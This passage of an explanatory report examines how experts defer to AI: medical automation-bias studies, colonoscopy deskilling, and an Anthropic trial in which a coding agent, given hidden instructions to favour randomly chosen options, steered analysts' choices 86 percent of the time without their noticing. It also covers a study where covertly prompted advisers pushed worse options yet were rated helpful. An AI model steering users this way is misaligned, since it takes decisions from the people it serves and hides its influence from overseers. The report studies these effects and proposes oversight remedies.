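The researchers used a threshold of 25 percent, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires, and called an estimate correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true value. They counted a judgement as overturned if the expert's first estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was wrong too. This happened in 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7 percent. An earlier review had found rates of 6 to 11 percent in other medical specialties.

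The 7 percent is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share would be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers anyway. No group judged the images twice without AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 changes.

Good advice corrected a wrong first judgement only 29 times, fewer than the 38 changes for the worse. The experts' estimates could still improve on average, because an estimate can move closer to the true figure without changing the judgement. If the true figure is 40 percent and an expert moves from 60 to 45, her error shrinks by 15 points, but she was already on the correct side of the cutoff. If the true figure is 20 percent and she moves from 24 to 26, her error grows by only two points, but she crosses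 the cutoff and her judgement becomes wrong.

In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, an expert who first estimated 20 percent and then saw the AI's estimate of 40 would end up near 29, on the other side of the line. The experts moved towards the AI even when its estimate was worse than their own, though they moved less in those cases, and although giving a good adviser nearly equal weight can be sensible. There were 19 overturned judgements both with and without the ten-second limit, but their average error was 28 points with the limit and 19 without it.

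More experienced experts relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance averaged 0.51, and experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, other things being equal. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, though this result was borderline. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Confidence was higher with the AI overall, so some experts may have felt surest when they were mostly repeating its answer. Alternatively, seeing that the AI's answer matched their own may have made them more confident.

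### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

The pathologists never learned which of their estimates were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two online experiments that gave a total of 223 physicians that kind of feedback. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because both groups recovered at the same rate. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

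In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave it to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56 percent of the others. Treating the others as often would lead to about 170 more recoveries for every 1,000 of them. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

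The physicians' own decisions made the AI's mistake harder to notice. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 19 of them recovered. In the other group, she treated about 17, and about 12 recovered. The success rate was the same, but she had more successes to remember from the first group and only about three untreated patients there for comparison.

In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, although the correct rating was zero. The accurate-looking rating of 51 in the first experiment may therefore show only that unsure people choose the middle of a scale.

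Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could have been reasonable. Doctors learn to respect tested protocols, and these physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI worked. That is a good defence of their early decisions but a weaker one of their final ratings, especially in the second experiment, where a typical physician had seen about 25 untreated patients, of whom about 18 recovered. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others, so excessive trust does not easily explain the results. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task.

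### How average gains and harmful deference coexist

Suppose a doctor and an AI each decide whether 1,000 patients have a disease. The doctor alone would be right on 800 and the AI on 900, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 260 patients. If the doctor cannot tell which of them is right and defers to the AI half the time, she corrects 90 of her own mistakes and abandons 40 correct diagnoses, so she is right on 850 patients instead of 800. A trial would correctly show that AI had improved her accuracy by five percentage points, even though she misdiagnosed 40 patients she would have diagnosed correctly alone. Her deferring still reduces total harm unless those 40 errors are, on average, more than 2.25 times as harmful as the 90 she avoided.

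In general, if the doctor's accuracy is *d*, the AI's is *a*, and she gives way in a fraction *r* of disagreements regardless of who is right, her accuracy changes by *r*(*a* − *d*). She improves if the AI is more accurate than she is and gets worse if it is less accurate. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60 percent and she keeps giving way half the time, she corrects 60 mistakes but abandons 160 correct diagnoses, and is right on only 700 patients. Giving way at the same rate that helped her before now lowers her accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors similarly fell below their unaided accuracy once the AI became unreliable.

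If the doctor defers to the AI at a fixed rate, whether it is right or wrong, she can never do better than the more accurate of the two. With the AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 patients, she would do better by always following it. To do better than the AI, she has to defer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If she accepted 70 percent of its corrections and only 20 percent of its errors, she would gain 126 correct diagnoses, lose 16, and be right on 910 patients.

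The same reasoning applies to cancers that the AI does not mark. If an AI missed 100 of 1,000 cancers, and radiologists' detection of those fell from 71 to 39 percent as in the eye-tracking study, they would miss 32 cancers they would have found without the AI. They could make up for this by finding 32 more of the 900 that the AI marked, an improvement of less than four percentage points. So there could have been a good deal of harmful deference in MASAI, though the result does not show how much.

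Doctors can also defer to AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. Their median scores were 76 percent with it and 74 percent without, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, but checking a full diagnosis can take as much thought as making one.

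### Skills after the AI is switched off

The doctor in the example would always diagnose 800 patients correctly on her own, but regular use of AI might lower that number. The main evidence of such deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. They looked back at 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI, either in the three months before their centres introduced it or in the three months after.

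Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

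It is less clear that the AI caused the drop in detection. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, or compare these centres with others that had not adopted the AI. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompts and searched less actively when it was off, a habit that might be easier to reverse. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

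Even if the AI caused the whole fall, patients might still be better off overall. In the randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 14.4 points, and in Poland the rate without AI fell by 6.0 points. If both figures held in one clinic, it would find adenomas in more patients than before as long as it used AI in at least 30 percent of its colonoscopies. Patients it examined without AI, for instance when the software was out of service, would be less likely than before to have an adenoma found.

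## Analysts and programmers working with AI agents

In most of the medical studies, researchers could compare each doctor's decision with a correct answer, but in many professional decisions competent people could reasonably choose either of two options. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, now influence such decisions while they write code and analyse data. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that the agent does the calculations and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic published a randomised trial of that assumption in October 2026.

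### A farm programme with more than one defensible answer

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (estimating what effect something had) to analyse a set of records with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recommend a policy. The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40 percent of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and its threshold was a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent. It did not say how to measure productivity.

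The analysts had to make four decisions, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for each. One decision was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Suppose a farm that takes the advice harvests 6 percent more from the same land but spends 4 percent more to do it. Its yield per hectare rises by 6 percent, which clears the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar rises by only about 2 percent (1.06 divided by 1.04), which does not.

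They also had to choose how to compare farms. A levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with the others after correcting for recorded differences such as size. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. If enrolled farms went from 100 units to 108 and the others from 98 to 103, the enrolled farms gained 8 and the others 5, so the estimated effect of the service is 3 units. Comparing the final levels gives 5, before any correction. The levels adjustment misleads if the enrolled farms were already better in unrecorded ways, and difference-in-differences misleads if they would have improved faster even without the service.

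The other two decisions were whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more. Finally, the analysts had to recommend extending the service, stopping it, or running a one-year trial. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, each analytical choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points.

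For each analyst and each of the five decisions, a virtual coin flip set which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and defend it with the strongest argument the data supported. The agent was told not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted that position. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none guessed.

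### What the coin flips decided

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agent had had no influence. Agreement ranged from 92 percent on the measure of productivity to 81 percent on which farms to include.

Some of that agreement was coincidence, since an agent will sometimes favour what the analyst would have chosen anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore also compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 83). On a simple reading, the coin flip determined 72 of every 100 decisions, or nearly three of each analyst's four. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless,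 and the agent happened to favour it in half of them, which adds 14 and brings the agreement to 86.

Analysts who already had a view often gave it up when the agent disagreed. In the 38 cases where they stated a preference before the agent did, they switched 60 percent of the time if the agent then disagreed, but only 6 percent if it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent proposed something different on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted the changes in a one-line reply. Forming a judgement first had not helped the doctors in the heart-sound experiment either.

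KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77 percent of decisions, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The article compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first proposal in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 percent when it favoured stopping. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, so chance could explain it. They also estimate that the agent's preference made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result is even less certain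 (p = 0.110). The trial randomly assigned only about 25 analysts to each group, so it could easily have missed real effects of this size.

By then, the earlier decisions had largely determined the recommendation, which depended on whether the estimated gain cleared the board's threshold. The coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, and four inputs can fit fewer than 50 recommendations partly by luck, so the true figure may be lower. But it suggests that someone who approves only the final recommendation is involved too late to control it.

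### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. They rated their confidence from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation). Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, compared with 73 for the rest.

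These answers are weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. The survey question was why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give the argument rather than its source, without meaning to deny the agent's role. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a board reading those explanations would not have learned how much the agent had decided.

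Experts can misjudge what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The listed price swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

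### Why checking for errors would not help

Studies of over-reliance usually count how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice, which assumes that each decision has a correct answer. In Anthropic's trial both options were defensible, so an analyst could follow the agent every time and make no mistake. The trial therefore concerns who makes the decision and whether the expert knows who is making it.

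Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to make everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some consulted an AI adviser with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral one. Someone who carefully compared the fitness trackers could have shown that the advice was bad, whereas a colleague who checked the code and statistics in Anthropic's trial might have found nothing to correct.

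Letting an agent choose between two good options can be a problem, because the options could lead to opposite advice and the choice depends partly on what the client wants. Counting every farm equally suits a board that wants most members to benefit, while weighting by production suits one that wants the largest total harvest. Although human colleagues influence one another too, the board would expect its analyst to consider its goal when choosing a method, and in most cases a coin flip determined the choice.

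An agent can also influence many more people than a colleague can. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it what to favour, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. They warn that teams using the same model could create a false consensus, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). If ten analysts choose independently between two options they find equally good, the chance that at least nine choose the same one is about 2 percent. If they all use an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 58 percent. A client who heard that nine out of ten analysts agreed would probably be reassured, as the Royal Majesty's captain was when the chart matched the radar map.

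Some uniformity may be an improvement, because human analysts have biases too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many research teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' estimates varied with their attitudes to immigration. When two coding agents did the analysis, their estimates barely changed if they were told to start from an anti-immigration belief. One agent's average effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Agents might therefore reduce the influence of researchers' politics, although being given a belief in a prompt is not the same as holding it. But any bias the agents had would affect every team that used them.

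### How strong the trial's evidence is

Researchers usually register their analysis plan before a trial starts, so that they cannot choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 participants had begun. This matters little for the main result, because a coin flip set the agent's preferences and no reasonable choice of analysis would produce a 72-point difference if there were no effect. Late registration would matter more for a borderline result, but the two borderline results here were not statistically significant.

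The bigger uncertainty is how far the result applies to ordinary work. The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and without that instruction it might argue less firmly or mention the alternative more often. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and might have resisted the agent more in their own field. Nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

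Anthropic was also studying its own product. The main finding is unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, but another comparison favours the product. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent users. 新智元 says these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results, but the gap is large. An employer could reasonably accept an agent's influence on judgement calls if it prevented that many invalid analyses. Similarly, AI can improve doctors' average accuracy while leading them into some mistakes.

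### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Experts can also be wrong about how much an AI tool helps them. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools.

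The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed they had saved 20 percent, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI. The slowdown was hard for them to notice because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Work may also feel faster when it takes less effort.

The slowdown itself is now over. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial were taking about 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimated saving for new recruits was 4 percent. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and it decided to change the experiment's design. The models have also improved. In *AI R&D-relevant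 model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The finding about self-assessment may hold up better than the finding of a slowdown, since it did not depend only on how good the tools were. A programmer who no longer works without AI has even less to compare her speed with, so she could now underestimate the benefit as easily as overestimate it.

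### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Although experts often follow an agent and misjudge its effects, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that their expertise still matters. The company used Claude to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

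Sessions counted as verified successes if the user achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Most of the benefit came from being competent rather than an expert. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 percent. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts still reached it 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of these sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7 percent.

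These comparisons adjusted for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and the user's broad occupation. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a user whose session went badly for another reason may have looked less expert. Anthropic also could not see whether people later used the code.

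Passing tests provides little evidence about judgement calls. Anthropic estimated that users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry them out. In the trial, the analysts formally made every analytical decision too. A transcript can show who approved a choice, but not whether that person would have made it alone.

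Experts also had more to check. Each instruction in a typical expert session led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Reading 3,200 words at 240 words a minute takes about 13 minutes. Delegating more work at a time gives the expert fewer chances to question a choice before the agent builds on it, though it may still be a sensible use of expertise.

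In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants, and talked through their thinking as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. An analysis can run without errors and satisfy its user even though its method does not answer the question. Experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. This does not necessarily conflict with the coding sessions, where experts got more done, because the two studies measured different things.

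### Graders who corrected an AI more than a person

Experts do not always defer to AI. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed identical suggested grades for the same student work, but the researchers told some of them that the suggestions came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader.

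When a suggested grade was harsher than the expert would have given, experts raised it more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker reports that the "equity gap" was 22 percent larger in the AI group, and attributes this to experts respecting another person's judgement more than an AI's. Without an agreed correct grade for each piece of work, we cannot tell from the size of the corrections which group graded better. Experts who think AI graders are too strict would also have a reason to correct them more.

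The analysts in Anthropic's trial also knew they were working with an AI, but they usually followed it. This may be because the graders saw a finished suggestion and had their own standard to compare it with, whereas the analysts heard the agent's arguments while still forming their opinions. The graders also only had to overrule a number, while an analyst who disagreed with the agent had to answer its reasons.

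## Design, training and legal requirements for effective human oversight

Experts may resist an AI more when they have their own standard to compare it with, as the graders did. If so, designers can improve oversight by changing what the AI shows people and when. Engineers and psychologists have tested many such changes, and lawmakers have begun to require some.

### Displays that show a change or a failure

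The Royal Majesty's receiver had detected that it had lost its satellite signal, and flight 447's computers had rejected the airspeed readings, but neither system showed its crew this in a form they could use. A better display would show the machine's mode, the source of its data and how the values are changing. On the ship, the radar map could have labelled the position "estimated" and drawn a circle around it that widened by half a mile every hour. By the second evening, the circle would have shown that the ship might be 15 miles off course, close to the shallows near Nantucket. A trend display would reveal the leak in Bainbridge's tank by showing the inlet valve opening steadily further while the level stayed constant.

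A label on a screen may not be enough, because a busy operator is often looking elsewhere. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, had pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed mode without a command. Pilots who felt a vibration on the wrist noticed more of these changes, and sooner, than pilots with only the visual display. The vibration did not disrupt their other tasks. But every new signal competes with the existing ones for the operator's attention, as flight 447's altitude tone did, so a designer who adds a signal may need to remove another.

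Some experimental evidence supports Bainbridge's rule that automation should fail obviously. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), online participants tried to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. Whenever the AI was wrong, its suggested path went through a wall. The 15 participants who saw the path turn blue beyond the wall accepted none of the wrong exits.

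The software could colour the path only because it had a map of the walls, and a program with that map could have rejected the path itself. Visible failure is therefore most useful when a machine can detect a problem but cannot solve it, as when a receiver cannot pick up any satellites. It does not help when an AI misreads a scan and the software does not detect the mistake. Failing visibly can also mean losing a useful function. The redesigned MCAS turns itself off if its two sensors disagree, which is acceptable because pilots rarely need it, but a missile-defence system that shut down at every inconsistency could leave a city undefended.

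### Alarms for rare events

An automatic monitor avoids the lapses of attention that boredom causes in people, but if the event it detects is rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose a pump develops a dangerous fault in one hour out of 10,000. A monitor checks the pump every hour, detects 99 percent of faults, and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the hours without one. In a million hours, the pump will have 100 faults, and the monitor will detect 99 of them. It will also give 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 hours, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, just under 1 percent, will be real.

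If *p* is the fault rate, *s* the share of faults that the monitor detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the fault rate for half of the alarms to be real. For this pump, the engineers would have to reduce false alarms a hundredfold.

An operator who ignores every alarm from the pump will be right 99 percent of the time. The engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more faults. They could instead have it show how likely a fault is. Suppose it shows red when the evidence is strong and amber when it is weak. The red alarms might include 70 real faults and only ten false alarms, so seven in eight would be real. The other 29 detected faults would be among about 10,000 amber alarms. The operator can respond to red alarms immediately and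 check amber ones when there is time.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested alarms of this kind on people who had to track a target while monitoring a set of numbers. They found that showing the likelihood could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their load. However, operators may learn to ignore amber altogether and miss the 29 faults. The stated likelihood also has to be accurate. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's advertised accuracy gave doctors a reason to doubt what they heard when the AI failed.

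### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to stop the machine's answer from becoming the starting point for the user's own. The widely cited *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested it with 199 online participants, who saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

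When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those with some kind of forcing. Participants with forcing found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those without it. But people without any AI were right on 49 percent of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

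Across all the questions, participants found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it, which was not a significant difference. Since the forced group did much better when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67 percent against 72), apparently because forced participants rejected some good advice as well as bad.

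Rejecting good advice matters more as the AI improves. If the same proportions held for an AI that erred in 1% of cases, forcing would add 19 correct answers and remove about 500 in every 10,000 cases. These figures are too rough for a forecast, and people might resist a better AI less. Still, the figures suggest reserving forcing for decisions in which bad advice is unusually likely or harmful.

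Buçinca and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. This did not significantly change their answers compared with an explanation alone, so stating a likelihood does not always help.

Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. Judging first did not help the doctors who listened to heart sounds. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They particularly failed to help people who do not enjoy mental effort. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

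A question about the AI's reasoning may work better than a delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and did not make the task more demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants thought it more helpful. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which kind of forcing works. In the experiment with meals, the participants who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

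### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A good explanation makes a machine's answer easier to check, so checking is more often worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants mazes of three sizes, and for some participants the AI highlighted its whole path instead of just naming an exit. In the largest mazes, participants who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits, since following a line is much easier than solving the maze. The path made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it took about as much effort as solving the maze.

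The stakes mattered too. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In these experiments, a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong path, but a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a model's responses. An explanation is more useful if it directs the user to something she can check, such as a spot on a scan or a clause in a contract.

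### The effort of correcting a mistake

Disagreeing with a machine often takes more work than agreeing, because the person who rejects a suggestion has to supply a better one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Everyone could mark a figure as wrong, but half also had to enter the right one when they did.

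The extra work of entering the right figure made people mark fewer of the AI's figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who did not have to do this work, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

An employer who most wants to avoid missed errors should let operators flag a doubt with one click and have someone else make the correction. If needless corrections are a serious problem, requiring a little extra work from operators may help.

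A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference in this experiment, perhaps because few people expected to win it. Attitudes mattered more, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate. The kind of error mattered most. Participants caught 82 percent of garbled numbers but only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise, and making mistakes convenient to correct does not help people who lack the knowledge to see them.

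Operators may also do less of the work the machine leaves to them. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports an experiment in which experts labelled passages of text, some with a tool that suggested labels. The median expert with the tool labelled 58 percent of the passages for which it offered no suggestion, while the median expert without the tool labelled 74 percent of those passages.

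Most of the experiments on forcing, explanations and correction used online workers, who had little stake in the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. This difference is a good reason to test remedies on the people who will use them. But airline pilots and radiologists made the same kinds of errors in realistic simulations, so experts are still susceptible.

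### Training that includes failures

Warning people that a machine can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In the process-plant experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw the diagnostic aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more, though still not completely.

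In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tried the same approach with missed alarms. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. For about half of them, the alarm failed to report two of ten faults during training. When it first missed a fault in the main test, 18 percent of these students overlooked the problem, compared with 80 percent of those who had only received a warning. The two groups did about equally well at the second miss, probably because the warned students had learned from the first.

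The training did not carry over to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whether or not they had experienced missed alarms. Trainers therefore have to demonstrate each kind of failure that matters. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS similarly left out the other warnings that a broken sensor would cause.

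Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students with a similar simulation. Nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it give a wrong diagnosis earlier in the session. Five of these 11 people had looked at all the evidence they needed to reject the diagnosis, but four of the five seemed not to have taken it in, so telling them to look at more data would not have helped.

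Both experiments measured the benefit on the day of the training, so they do not show how long it lasts. Failure training also requires paying for trainers and simulators, and demonstrating too many failures could teach people to ignore good advice. In the experiment with 88 students, a single failure sharply reduced trust in the aid, and trust was slow to recover even though the aid's next diagnoses were all correct.

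### Planted errors and scheduled manual practice

Continuing to show people failures while they work can help them remember the lesson. Airport security uses threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, a message reveals that the threat was artificial.

Screeners need this because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

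With planted errors, an employer can also measure how well people supervise a reliable machine. If the machine fails once in 10,000 cases, a reviewer must check about a million cases to see 100 failures. By planting errors, the employer can show her 100 in a few months. If she catches 80 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 71 to 87 percent. That rate applies only to the kinds of error the employer thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the artificial ones.

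Someone has to remove every planted error. The picture of a gun disappears from the screen, but a mistake left in a patient's record or a bank's software could do real harm. Planted errors also cannot test judgement calls such as those in Anthropic's trial, because neither option was wrong.

Regular manual work can improve monitoring as well as preserve skill. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used flight tasks like those in the gauge experiments. Partway through, they had some participants monitor the engine by hand for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, these participants caught significantly more of its failures than those whose automation had stayed on throughout.

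Operators perform worse while they practise with the machine off. At the adenoma detection rates in the randomised colonoscopy trial described earlier, a clinic that did one in ten procedures without AI would lower its overall detection rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Simulators avoid this drop, but they have to cover the skills that people actually lose, which were mainly mental for the airline pilots in Casner's study.

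### Designing AI agents around their overseers

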